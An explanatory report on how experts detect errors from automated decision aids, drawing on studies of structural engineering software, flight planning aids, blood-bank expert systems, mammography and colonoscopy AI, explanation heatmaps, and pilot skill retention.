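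This suggests that engineers can learn these checks without years of experience. But Hanson designed both the lessons and the test, and his students had practised the kind of explanation that earned marks. Practising engineers may recognize a bad result without being able to explain exactly why it is wrong. The students were still behind the engineers in picking the right answer, which matters more for catching a tool's errors.

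In the test, students were also told to judge whether the answers were reasonable, whereas an engineer with a deadline in an office has to decide to do that.

### The dispute over hand calculation

Many senior engineers believe their younger colleagues trust computers too much because they have done too few calculations by hand. Thomas argues that repeated hand calculation gives engineers a feel for structures, so they know almost by instinct what load a beam can carry. Someone who only enters numbers into a program sees the answer but not the steps. In Hanson's interviews, engineers found 22 of the 87 problems through previous experience, which he says cannot be taught.

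*Basic Philosophy*, an essay on the website of the engineer Iain MacLeod, accepts that young engineers may understand structures less well but disputes the explanation. It argues that engineers used to learn mainly by examining their results. They expected to make mistakes in long calculations, so they checked whether each answer looked right. People do not usually expect mistakes from a computer, so they pass its results on without thinking about them.

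If that is correct, firms and universities can solve the problem by requiring engineers to examine computer results. The essay even argues that computers offer a better chance to learn, because they show an engineer far more of a structure's behaviour than a hand calculation would. It compares the engineer to an electronics designer, who must choose the right chip and make sure it works in the circuit but does not need to know how it works inside. It still recommends rough hand calculations as checks.

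The two sides therefore agree that engineers should do some hand calculations, but disagree about whether judgment comes from doing many of them. Hanson's findings support the view that people can learn to evaluate results through direct teaching. But he did not compare students who calculated by hand with students who never did, and structural analysis courses normally include a good deal of hand calculation. His students may have needed that background to benefit from the lessons.

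*Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, called for more emphasis on basic mechanics in teaching and for programs that automatically warn users of possible errors.

Hand calculation also proved useful once engineers could no longer trust the software. Statoil needed a replacement platform quickly, and correcting the computer analysis would have taken too long, so the engineers went back to the slide-rule methods they had used for the first platforms of this type, about 20 years earlier. Collins and colleagues report that by the time new computer results were available, the engineers had designed the whole structure by hand and the builders had finished most of it. The new base was joined to its deck in April 1993. This was possible partly because some of the firms' engineers still remembered the old methods. Hanson notes that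 engineers who learned to find errors in long hand calculations are now retiring.

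## Does it matter whether the expert or the tool goes first?

The Sleipner engineers checked results by hand, but they let the software choose which places to check. If they had first made their own list of risky places, it might have included the tricells, which had cracked on an earlier platform. A decision aid can show its answer before the expert begins, when the expert asks for it, or after the expert reaches a conclusion. Researchers have tried these arrangements in flight planning, blood testing and radiology.

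### A flight planner in three versions

When a thunderstorm blocks an airliner's path, the pilots need a new route that avoids the storm without wasting fuel. In *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested three versions of a computer aid for this task with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying.

In every version, pilots could view maps of the current and forecast weather and sketch a route by clicking on navigation points. The computer then calculated the fuel and flying time. Ten pilots had only this sketching tool. Another ten could also set limits on turbulence and rain and ask the computer for the shortest route within those limits. For the last ten, the computer displayed its own route as soon as each case began, though the pilots could still request other routes or sketch their own.

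All the pilots worked through the same four cases. In the third, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the computer first suggested a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it sent the aircraft east through a gap between two severe thunderstorms, which could have grown and merged. A route farther west was more sensible.

| Version | Pilots who explored more than one direction in detail | Pilots who chose the poor route |
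|---|---|---|
| Sketching only | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Computer's route on request | 3 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Computer's route shown at once | 9 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The pilots who saw the computer's route at once chose it most often, but the gap between one in ten and four in ten is only three pilots. If the sketching and automatic versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would still appear about 30% of the time. The experiment also included only one poor suggestion, so the result may depend on that particular storm.

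The first case gives firmer evidence that the versions changed how pilots thought. On a flight from Portland to Illinois, all 30 pilots went north around a storm. Of the 20 who could get a route from the computer, 18 took its suggestion. Only two of the ten who sketched their own routes chose that path, and six stayed farther from the storm. A difference that large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.004).

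The pilots thought aloud, which helped the researchers see where their reasoning diverged. To draw a route, the sketchers had to choose the next navigation point at the edge of the storm. They zoomed in, saw how close the shorter path came to the bad weather, and considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most of the others looked at the finished route on a national map, where it seemed fine. Both paths were acceptable in this case, so there was no error to catch. But the sketchers were already questioning the forecast, which would expose the poor route in the third case.

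### Why the pilots did not accept the route blindly

Nine of the ten pilots who saw the computer's route from the start also worked out at least one alternative. So at least three of the four who chose the computer's poor route had compared it with another, rather than complacently accepting it at a glance.

One participant compared the computer's route with the original plan before he looked at the weather. He then sketched a western route, but the forecast showed moderate turbulence over the last third of the flight, so he went back to the computer's route. He later told the researchers that he would prefer the western route.

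Several pilots in this group ruled out the western route because of one fault, saw no other option, and accepted the eastern route by default. But the computer had chosen the eastern route because it had no forecast turbulence, so that route was bound to look better in a comparison based on forecast turbulence. Its weakness was that the forecast might be wrong. The pilots put real effort into checking the route, but their check was not independent because they used the same forecast the computer had used to choose it.

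Layton and colleagues therefore consider "overreliance" too shallow a label. It suggests that pilots should trust the computer less, but a designer can't tell from it what to change.

Sketching did not guarantee a good decision either. The one sketcher who chose the poor route came up with it himself. At each point he picked the next leg that kept him away from the nearest storm, and he never compared going east with going west. He too said afterwards that west was clearly better.

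### What sketching cost

In the second case, a flight from Oakland to Joliet, Illinois, the computer suggested the better route, which went north of a storm, where the winds were favourable. Four of the ten sketchers went south into a headwind, which used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer. Three of the sketchers had never displayed the winds. Of the 20 pilots with access to the computer's suggestions, 19 went north. In the third case, one sketcher flew east around the whole storm system and used 24% more fuel than the western route needed.

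Whether sketching is worth the extra flight time depends on how often the computer fails. Suppose its route is poor on one flight in 100, and pilots behave as they did in the second and third cases. Over 1,000 flights, sketching would prevent three poor routes compared with showing the computer's route at once, but it would add eight minutes to about 400 flights, or 53 hours in total. The added time is probably lower in practice, because the second case was unusually hard for sketchers: the storm looked smaller to the south and the headwind was easy to miss. In the fourth case, which offered fewer plausible routes, it made little difference which version pilots used.

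As a compromise, Layton and colleagues suggested that the computer show the best route on each side of the storm. The pilot would then have to compare the two routes, and might notice that one depended on the forecast being right. But they warned that pilots might consider only the routes on display and overlook a better one.

The team later extended the work to airline dispatchers, who plan and monitor flights from the ground. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the design of cooperative problem-solving systems*, concluded from results for 27 dispatchers and 30 pilots that an early suggestion can influence how people assess the situation as well as how they compare the options. Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, in *Weasel*, a paper on a military planning aid, add that the harm in that study seemed smaller when people explored the problem before they saw the computer's solution.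 They also mention another remedy, which the flight-planning researchers had proposed but not tested: the person makes a plan and the computer comments on it.

### Software that comments on the expert's work

Philip Smith, one of the flight-planning researchers, worked with a different team to test that remedy in blood-bank work. Before some transfusions, a technologist has to identify antibodies in the patient's blood that would attack donated red cells. She mixes the patient's serum with sample cells that carry known markers, called antigens. If cells with a certain antigen do not react, the patient probably lacks the matching antibody, so the technologist can rule it out. She continues until only one or a few candidates remain. This usually works, but a weak antibody may produce no visible reaction, so someone who applies the rule mechanically can rule out the right answer.

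*Dealing with brittleness in the design of expert systems for immunohematology* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1996) compared two roles for an expert system in a pilot study with 32 certified technologists. In one version, the computer completed parts of the analysis when the technologist asked. In the other, called critiquing, the technologist did the whole analysis while the computer monitored her work and commented on mistakes. Technologists made 29% more errors when the computer did parts of the analysis than when it critiqued their work.

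If a computer wrongly rules out an antibody, the technologist gets a shorter list of candidates that is missing the right one, and nothing about the list looks odd. To catch the error, she would have to redo the step herself. If she rules out antibodies first and the computer flags one of those decisions, she knows why she made it and can judge whether the flag is correct.

*Interactive critiquing as a form of decision support* (1999), by Guerlain, Smith and others, later tested whether critiquing also beats working with no help. In three of the four test cases, no technologist who used the critiquing system reached a wrong diagnosis. The researchers chose the fourth case because the system's knowledge was deficient there. In that case, technologists who used the system made some wrong diagnoses, but fewer than those who worked without it.

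That last result is the most interesting for error detection, because a system with a gap in its knowledge might be expected to mislead people. A likely explanation is that a critic can be useful without having the answer, for example by pointing out that the technologist skipped a step or that her conclusion does not fit one of the reactions. She also has her own analysis to check the critic's comments against.

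Still, the evidence comes from four cases in one kind of laboratory work, and only one of them tested a deficiency in the system. Antibody identification also suits critiquing unusually well. It has definite steps that technologists can each mark on the screen, so the computer can comment on their work before they reach a conclusion. A radiologist may look at a shadow and dismiss it in a second without leaving any such record, so the software can comment only on her final decision.

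### Why reading first did not protect mammogram readers

Results from the early mammography software seem to contradict this. Radiologists were told to read the film before looking at the prompts, yet readers in the British and American tests still found fewer of the cancers that the software had not marked.

Part of the explanation is that nothing enforced the order or made readers commit to a first impression, so they could look at the prompts early or drop a suspicion when no prompt confirmed it.

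The other reason is that a prompting program responds only to the film, whereas the critiquing system in the blood-bank studies responded to the technologist's own analysis. A prompting program places the same marks whether the radiologist has found a cancer, found nothing or not yet looked, so she has to work out for herself whether a mark conflicts with her opinion. Most marks don't, because they point to something harmless that she has already considered. A critique appears only when something the expert has done conflicts with the software's analysis, so it gives her a specific reason to look again.

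The two designs also differ in what the expert learns when the software flags nothing. With prompts, an unmarked film can influence a radiologist who is still making up her mind. A critic that flags only her decisions to pass a woman as healthy gives her no reassurance until she has decided, and it cannot lead her to reverse a decision to recall the woman.

Answering first ensures that an expert has her own opinion, but it does not fully protect her from bad advice, because she may still give that opinion up. The dermatology participants in Liu's reanalysis had all answered first, and wrong advice still lowered their accuracy.

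### Marks that stay hidden

*Computer-aided detection of masses at mammography* (Hupse et al., 2013) tested software that worked more like a critic, keeping its marks hidden until the reader clicked on a suspicious spot. If the software had marked that spot too, its suspicion score appeared. Nine screening radiologists and three residents read 200 mammograms this way and also with ordinary prompts. At the low false-alarm rates typical of screening, accuracy rose from 0.57 without the software to 0.62 with the hidden marks, but did not change with ordinary prompts.

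An aid is not necessarily safe just because people have to ask for it. The pilots in the middle group had to ask for the computer's route, and three of ten chose the poor one. The blood-bank technologists who had to ask the computer to do part of their analysis made more errors than those whose work it critiqued. Both groups were asking the computer to do the work. The readers in Hupse's study, by contrast, could ask only about a spot they had found themselves, so they still had to search the whole image.

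However, hidden marks cannot draw attention to a tumour that the radiologist has not noticed, which was the original purpose of computer-aided detection. A radiologist who clicks on a faint shadow and sees no score may also still decide that it is harmless, just as she might with an ordinary unmarked film. Hupse and colleagues measured overall accuracy, which does not show how well readers did on the cancers that the software missed.

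Trafton Drew, a psychologist at the University of Utah, and his colleagues examined what happens when the software misses a target, though with students and artificial images. In the experiment, described in AuntMinnie's *Initially hiding CAD findings could improve mammography*, 30 students searched for a perfectly formed letter T among Ls and imperfect Ts, with and without software that marked likely targets. They were much less likely to find a T that the software had missed. The effect was larger when only 10% of the images contained a T than when half did, which is worrying for screening because cancers are far rarer than that.

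The researchers then repeated the experiment with 31 new students, but showed the software's finding only after a student had selected a spot. This time the software's misses did not affect the students' performance. The software still helped a little when targets were rare, but not when they were common.

This is the clearest evidence that delaying the tool's marks can remove the harm caused when it fails to mark a target. But a student who has found a T can confirm its shape by looking closely, while a radiologist may study a shadow for a long time without knowing what it is. Delaying the marks therefore probably helps more with finding something than with judging what it is.

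### Alerts after a normal reading

The largest test of a delayed warning is PRAIM, a study of 463,094 women in Germany's screening programme, which Eisemann and colleagues published in 2025. Two radiologists read each mammogram and could choose whether to use the AI. If a radiologist judged an examination normal but the AI rated it highly suspicious, an alert, which the researchers called the safety net, showed her the suspicious area and prompted her to reconsider. The alert works like a critique because it responds to the radiologist's own decision.

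The alert appeared for 3,959 examinations, or 1.5% of those in the AI group. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, and 204 women turned out to have breast cancer, about one for every 19 alerts. With the older software, a radiologist might see 2,000 marks for every one or two that pointed to a cancer she had missed. Much of the improvement must come from a better algorithm and from alerting only at very high scores. But waiting for the radiologist's decision also removes every mark on cancers she has already found and on healthy women she has already decided to recall.

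Overall, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 5.7 without it, and they recalled about the same share of women. The study was not randomized, so the groups may have differed in ways the statistical adjustments did not remove. Some of the 204 women's cancers would have been found without the alert, because a second radiologist read the same images.

The alert catches the radiologist's errors, though, not the AI's. In PRAIM the AI also labelled more than half of the examinations as normal, and radiologists could see that label before they started reading, so for those women the tool went first. Radiologists still found 20 cancers among them, so they caught some of the AI's misses. Nobody can tell from the study how many they overlooked, because it did not include cancers diagnosed between screenings.

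The alert might make radiologists less careful, since they know it will appear if they miss an obvious cancer. Nishikawa had the same concern about test readers who rushed the first reading because they knew the marks were coming. A hospital could look for this by switching the alert off for a random sample of examinations, without telling the radiologists which ones, and comparing what they found. A second reader would need to check the sample to protect the women in it.

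### Making people decide first

If experts benefit from going first, a designer could withhold the tool's answer until they have given their own. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested this and two similar methods with 199 people recruited online. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to replace an ingredient to cut the carbohydrates while keeping the flavour. A simulated AI made suggestions, about a quarter of which were wrong. Some had to decide before they saw the suggestion, some had to click to see it, and some had to wait for it to appear.

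These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than people who saw the suggestion immediately along with an explanation, but they still followed some. People who generally enjoy thinking hard benefited more than those who do not.

Participants tended to give the worst ratings to the designs that protected them best. The delay and the extra decision were a nuisance every time but helped only when the suggestion was wrong, which participants could not easily tell. The participants were lay people choosing ingredients, so the results may not carry over to doctors or pilots. But an expert with a full worklist has at least as much reason to resent an extra step, particularly if the tool is right far more than three-quarters of the time. If a clinic makes the step optional, the people who use it may be mainly those who would have thought carefully anyway.

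## Does it help if the tool shows its working?

Making experts answer first takes time and annoys them. A designer can instead show them more about how the tool reached its answer, hoping they will notice when the answer is wrong. People call this transparency, a word that covers four kinds of information, each of which exposes different errors.

| What the tool shows | Example | Errors it can expose | Errors it can leave hidden |
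|---|---|---|---|
| Its state | "DR" on the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver | The tool has lost an input or changed mode | A false signal that the tool processes as usual |
| Its confidence | A suspicion score of 35 out of 100 | An answer the tool rates as doubtful | A confident mistake |
| Its reasons | A heatmap, which colours the parts of an image that most influenced the AI | An answer based on something irrelevant | A wrong answer with a plausible reason |
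| Evidence | The X-ray itself, or a passage from a reference book | An answer that the evidence contradicts | An error that the evidence has no bearing on |

Showing the working helps only if the expert looks at it. The Royal Majesty's officers knew what "DR" meant but didn't notice it, and AccComp's accountants could see their program's calculations by pressing a key but rarely did.

### Heatmaps on mammograms

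Many researchers worry that a tool's explanations could do harm. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, a comparison of explanation methods, describes a "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation of wrong advice makes doctors trust the advice more. A 2026 study in *European Radiology*, led by Filippo Pesapane, found the opposite.

According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart, first alone, then with AI, and finally with AI and heatmaps. The AI categorized each mammogram by how suspicious it looked. In 30% of cases, the researchers secretly moved the AI's answer by one category to make it wrong but believable.

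When the AI's answer came first, radiologists followed its wrong advice in 36.1% of readings without heatmaps and 17.8% with them. When they gave their own answer first, they switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one in 33.9% of readings without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. The least experienced readers gained most from the heatmaps, but there were only two such readers.

The benefit may be smaller than these figures suggest. In the researchers' adjusted statistical model, heatmaps cut the odds of following wrong advice by 44% when the AI's advice came first. That would lower the rate from 36% to about 24%, not 18%. Every reader also used the heatmaps last, so some of the improvement may reflect experience with an AI that was often wrong.

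The way the researchers created the errors matters more, because they changed the AI's answer after it had analysed the image. If the heatmaps still came from the original analysis, they would have fitted the original answer better than the altered one. For example, a radiologist might have seen a suspicious mass highlighted in bright colour next to a category indicating low suspicion. When an AI makes its own mistake, the heatmap comes from the same faulty analysis, so it is more likely to match the wrong answer.

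Other studies of heatmaps are less encouraging. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes one in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. AI advice raised their accuracy from 82.5% to 87.7%. Adding heatmaps raised it only to 88.5%, and this further gain could be due to chance. However, these are average accuracies, which could hide a benefit on the cases the AI got wrong.

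A heatmap can also lead doctors to reject good advice. *A Concept-informed Interpretable Artificial Intelligence Framework for Breast Ultrasound Diagnosis* (2026) describes a case in which the AI correctly called a lesion malignant. Seven of the eight readers thought the heatmap highlighted the wrong region, and seven kept their original diagnosis of benign. The researchers selected this case because it was controversial, so it shows only that the problem can occur.

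### Can a heatmap distinguish right answers from wrong ones?

Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested this without human readers in *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* They trained two AI models on chest X-rays from one American hospital, then tested them at that hospital, a second American hospital and two hospitals in Vietnam. Between 47% and 66% of the models' reported findings were false alarms, depending on the model and site.

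The researchers measured how strongly each heatmap concentrated on the chest rather than on areas like the corner of the image. This measure mostly did not help to separate correct findings from false alarms, so a sensible-looking heatmap was little evidence that a finding was correct.

In Vietnam, 56.6% of one model's findings were false alarms. Keeping only the half with the highest confidence reduced this to 42.1%, compared with 50.3% for the half whose heatmaps were most centred on the chest. At the original hospital, selecting by heatmap raised the false alarm rate slightly, from 63.6% to 64.8%. Selecting by confidence worked better at every site, though it still left many false alarms.

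A false alarm usually arises because something in the chest resembles disease, so the colour falls on the chest just as it does for a real finding. For one of the two models, the link between heatmap and answer is exact. Before the software removes negative values, the numbers in the map obey this equation:

sum of the map = number of squares in the map × (the model's score − a constant)

The heatmap shows how much each part of the image contributed to the score, but it gives no independent evidence of whether the score is right.

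A radiologist can check that a heatmap's colour is inside the chest, and she can also examine the coloured spot to decide whether it looks like disease. When she examines the spot, her evidence comes from the X-ray, and the heatmap only shows her where to look, much as an ordinary prompt would. The heatmap is presumably least useful when the AI misses a cancer, because there may be no coloured spot to examine.

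### The cost of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the risk of accepting a wrong answer. Suppose a tool is wrong one time in 20, and each mistake takes an hour to put right. Accepting every answer adds an average of three minutes of correction per case, so even a perfect check saves time only if it takes less than three minutes. An explanation helps if it brings the check below that limit, but is of little use if reading it takes as long as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this was the case in many earlier experiments.

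Five experiments tested the idea with 731 people recruited online. Participants had to work out which of four exits led out of a maze, with suggestions from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some also saw the AI's path highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, the highlighted path crossed a wall.

People who saw the highlighted path accepted fewer wrong suggestions in mazes of 50 by 50 squares. The path made no clear difference in mazes of 10 by 10, which people could easily solve themselves, or in mazes of 25 by 25, where the researchers had expected it to help.

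When the AI listed its moves in words ("left, up, right"), the path was harder to follow, and people did no better than with no explanation. When the AI's path turned blue after crossing a wall, which made the mistake more obvious, none of the 15 people who saw it accepted a wrong suggestion. People also accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they earned 50 cents instead of one cent for each maze they got right.

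These results support the argument, but mazes are an unusually favorable test of it because anyone can see that a path through a wall is wrong. When an AI misreads a mammogram, there is no such obvious sign of the error.

Fok and Weld (2023) similarly argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets the user verify the answer. They collected 29 experimental results and checked whether the person and the AI together did better than either alone. The pair did better in all five experiments where the explanation allowed verification, but in only three of the other 24. In those three, the AI's answer and confidence score were enough without an explanation.

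The split may look cleaner than it is, because Fok and Weld themselves decided which explanations allowed verification and may already have known the results. They also looked at overall performance, not error detection.

Their most useful point for designers is that an explanation has to fit the question the user is asking. A highlighted path shows that an exit is reachable, but not that it is the nearest. To verify that, the user would need to see the shortest path to every exit. Layton and colleagues' proposal to show pilots the best route on each side of a storm follows the same logic, because a pilot who sees only one route cannot tell whether it is better than the alternatives.

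### Cheap checks that people skip

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (2026) simulated a network of people who influenced one another. Making the AI's answers easier to check did not by itself reduce the harm from relying on a poor AI, because people still saw others using its answers unchecked. Letting people see others' checks worked much better. The simulation shows how such an effect could arise but doesn't measure how strong it is in a real office.

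In *The Decision to Verify* (2026), some users who trusted chatbots accepted answers without checking them, even when they had fact-checking tools. Others used the chatbot itself to verify claims. *VArify* (2026), which presents a system for checking AI answers about food science, cites a study by Li and colleagues in which even specialists trusted wrong answers too much when the answers came with helpful-looking diagrams.

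Vasconcelos and colleagues' theory can explain some of this, since a person who thinks a tool is almost always right has little reason to check it, even when checking takes little effort. But people usually think that about a good decision aid.

A check can also be easy to run and reliable, but too narrow to show that an answer is right. In *The Price of an Explanation* (2026), an AI tried to solve 120 abstract puzzles by writing programs that reproduced the worked examples. A computer could test each program on the examples with no human effort. The AI found programs that passed this test for 106 puzzles, but it solved at most 68. So for at least 38 puzzles, it had an explanation that fitted all the examples but still did not get the right answer.

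### A diagnostic that locates the fault

Structural engineers have a more useful kind of transparency. *What is your structural model not telling you?* (Kannan, Hendry and Kaethner, 2016) describes ways to find hidden errors in finite element models, and a conference paper with the same title by Kannan, Hendry and Debney explains them.

A typical error is a panel that appears on the screen to touch its support but isn't connected to it, because each part has its own node where they meet. The program may still produce results, because it solves the equations for whatever structure the engineer has described.

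Such errors can make the equations extremely sensitive to rounding. Kannan and colleagues illustrate this with two equations:

0.913x + 0.659y = 0.254

0.780x + 0.563y = 0.217

The correct solution is x = 1 and y = −1. A computer that keeps only three digits gets x = −0.443 and y = 1. Putting those values back into the equations gives about 0.2545 and 0.2175, which almost fit, so an engineer who checked the solution this way might well accept it. The equations describe two nearly parallel lines, so a tiny rounding error moves their crossing point a long way.

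The condition number, written κ, measures this sensitivity. Engineering software typically works with about 16 digits, and in the worst case the number of correct digits in the computed movements is roughly:

16 − log₁₀ κ

Kannan and colleagues advise caution when κ exceeds 10¹¹, because the results could then have fewer than five correct digits. Their software estimates κ during the analysis and warns the engineer if it is too high.

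The warning does not identify the fault, which may be one bad connection among thousands, so the engineer runs a second analysis to find it. The software calculates patterns of movement that the structure resists unusually weakly or strongly (eigenvectors of K). It then uses those patterns to give each element a "virtual energy" and displays the elements with the highest values. A loose panel stands out because almost nothing resists its movement. A very short, thick beam can stand out because it is far stiffer than its surroundings.

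In one case, a model of a glass façade had 32,000 elements and a κ of about 10¹². The second analysis picked out two elements. The engineers found that a corner of the glass was attached to the wrong node, next to the spring that should have held it, so the panel could flap. Once they connected it properly, κ fell to 10⁸ and the warning disappeared.

The diagnostic gives the engineer a reason to doubt the model and a small place to look, where the mistake is easy to recognize. The engineer can also test the repair, since κ should fall if the repair removed the cause. If the program had instead justified its answer by listing the steps in its stress calculation, every step might have been correct, because it was accurately analysing a model with a loose panel.

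The software can also show where its force calculations have lost precision. If a one-metre bar moves 100 millimetres with the rest of a building but stretches by only 1 millimetre, the program has to calculate the stretch as a small difference between two large movements, which loses about two digits of precision.

These diagnostics miss many serious errors. The stiffness matrix K does not include the loads, so leaving out a whole floor's load would not change its condition number κ. The method probably would not have caught the Sleipner error, because nothing suggests that the elements were loose or excessively stiff. An engineer who sees no warning therefore cannot assume that the model is correct, just as a radiologist cannot assume that an unmarked mammogram is clear. Kannan and colleagues report that practising engineers have used the methods successfully, but they give examples and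 do not compare how many faults engineers find with and without the methods.

### An explanation or an independent source?

The structural diagnostic uses the same program and model as the tool, so it is not independent of it. It works because a loose part leaves a mathematical trace. Many errors leave no trace, and an expert needs evidence from outside the tool to catch them, because the tool's own explanation may repeat the mistake.

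*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023) compared explanations written by ChatGPT with passages retrieved from other sources in fact-checking experiments. When the explanation was wrong, people who saw it judged claims less accurately than people who saw the passages or no evidence at all. Showing passages and explanations together brought no further benefit, so putting a source beside a bad explanation may not undo its harm.

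In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) found much the same with a newer assistant. People relied on it too much when it showed its verdict, confidence and explanation, and trusted it more appropriately when it showed only search results and evidence.

Explanations can sometimes help. According to the review *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. But people relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself or the answer cited sources. Readers can spot a contradiction without knowing the right answer.

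An independent source therefore seems to be the better default, but this evidence comes from checking facts, where one passage can often settle the question. The source may also be less independent than it looks. If the tool chooses the passages, it can leave out one that contradicts its answer, just as the Sleipner engineers' software left the tricell walls off the list of places to check.

Having the evidence at hand is not enough either. The mammogram readers always had the X-ray in front of them and still overlooked cancers that the software had not marked.

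## Does practice without the tool, or practice with its failures, keep the skill alive?

Evidence on the screen helps only experts who still check it and can interpret it. In *Ironies of Automation*, a paper on industrial plants, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation threatens both the habit of checking and the skill of interpreting. Designers automate the parts of a job they understand and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Failures are rare and often difficult, and the operator no longer does the routine work that used to prepare her for them.

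Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators get the least practice. She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impossible. But simulators can't reproduce unforeseen faults, so she wanted training to teach general strategies as well as responses to particular faults.

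### Colonoscopy with the software switched off

The fall in doctors' unassisted adenoma detection that Sánchez describes, from 28.4% to 22.4%, took place at four Polish centres that introduced polyp-detection software in late 2021 and used it only on some days. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) followed 19 doctors, each of whom had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The first rate comes from 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the software was introduced, and the second from 648 done without it in the three months after.

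In the later period, doctors using the software found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. A trial run only in those months would have shown a gain of 2.9 percentage points from the software, even though the same doctors had found adenomas more often before they had it. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that randomized trials have overstated the software's benefit for this reason.

The later patients may also have had fewer adenomas to find, which would lower the rate with and without the software. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, so the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. Adjusting for age and sex barely changed the result, but the researchers did not know why more than a third of the patients had come for a colonoscopy. They also had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they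 could not tell whether the busier doctors had hurried.

The drop was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, and the men's smaller drop could easily be due to chance. About two thirds of the missing detections came from five people who had started with an unusually high rate, and such rates tend to fall on their own. The number of advanced adenomas per colonoscopy did not change, so any loss was mainly in less dangerous growths.

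Two later studies found no lasting decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with similar software. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least five millimetres.

| Doctors | Before | With the software | After its removal |
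|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the software was removed than before it was introduced. In Poland, the adjusted odds of finding an adenoma fell by 31%. The Norwegian results are compatible with no loss or with a fall of somewhat over 20%, so a loss as large as the Polish one is unlikely, but a smaller one is possible.

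The experienced doctors gained nothing from the software, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced doctors were still learning over an average of about two years, which could have hidden some loss of skill. The Norwegian measure also excludes the smallest polyps, and the Polish doctors may have lost the most skill at finding those.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, spent three years studying a Japanese centre that had detection software in half of its examination rooms. Doctors' detection rate without the software did not decline, and those who had started with high rates kept improving. But a letter in reply, *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), pointed out that doctors found more than twice as many invasive cancers in the group examined without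 the software. The letter suggests that the software draws doctors' attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. However, the study did not assign patients at random, so the groups may have had different numbers of cancers.

### Would regular days without the software help?

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter about the Polish study, argue that doctors who practise one part of a task less may be using their attention elsewhere, for example to expose hidden folds of the bowel. They consider this harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is absent or misleading. They therefore recommend scheduled practice with the software off, and separate audits of performance with and without it.

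The Polish doctors, however, already had a lot of such practice, doing 648 of their 1,382 later colonoscopies (47%) without the software. If their unassisted performance really declined, that practice did not prevent it.

The doctors had an average of 27 years' experience and did nearly half their work unaided during the three months, so they probably did not forget how to recognize an adenoma. If the effect is real, they more likely searched less attentively. Budzyń and colleagues suggest much the same, and Pedersen and colleagues think the effect may fade once the software is removed. The Finnish accountants, by contrast, had no unassisted practice for about seven years and could no longer do the task. Days without the tool may therefore preserve an expert's ability but not the habit of using that ability.

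The Polish study also did not measure whether doctors caught the software's errors. It measured how doctors performed with the software off, and they might have been better or worse at noticing polyps that the software missed while it was on. Budzyń and colleagues said in their reply to the letters that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses. Hospitals are nevertheless adding safeguards to preserve doctors' skills, according to *Hospitals face a new AI dilemma* (Diaz, 2026). Yuichi Mori, who worked on both the Polish and the Norwegian studies, said in *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) that there is still "no established solution against deskilling".

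### Which skills pilots kept

Airline pilots have used automation for much longer, and some of their skills have held up better than others. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots, averaging almost 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator. Only two said they practised at least sometimes with the main automatic systems off, but the group could still fly that way reasonably well. During the arrival phase, the pilots missed five of 48 assigned altitudes, by an average of 732 feet.

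The pilots had more trouble when they had to do the navigation computer's work. None had recently practised navigating with the older radio equipment, and when they used it they missed five of 32 assigned altitudes, by an average of 4,686 feet. Errors of several thousand feet suggest that a pilot had lost track of what the aircraft was supposed to do next, since imprecise flying would more likely produce errors of a few hundred feet.

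The researchers also secretly disabled the system that warns of instrument failures, then made instruments fail. In two cases, only the pilot's own heading indicator or altimeter was wrong, so the pilot could detect the fault by comparing it with the others in the cockpit. In the third, a blockage made all the airspeed readings wrong in the same way, so comparing them would not have revealed the fault. The pilots had more frequent and more serious problems with recognizing failures and navigating than with handling the controls.

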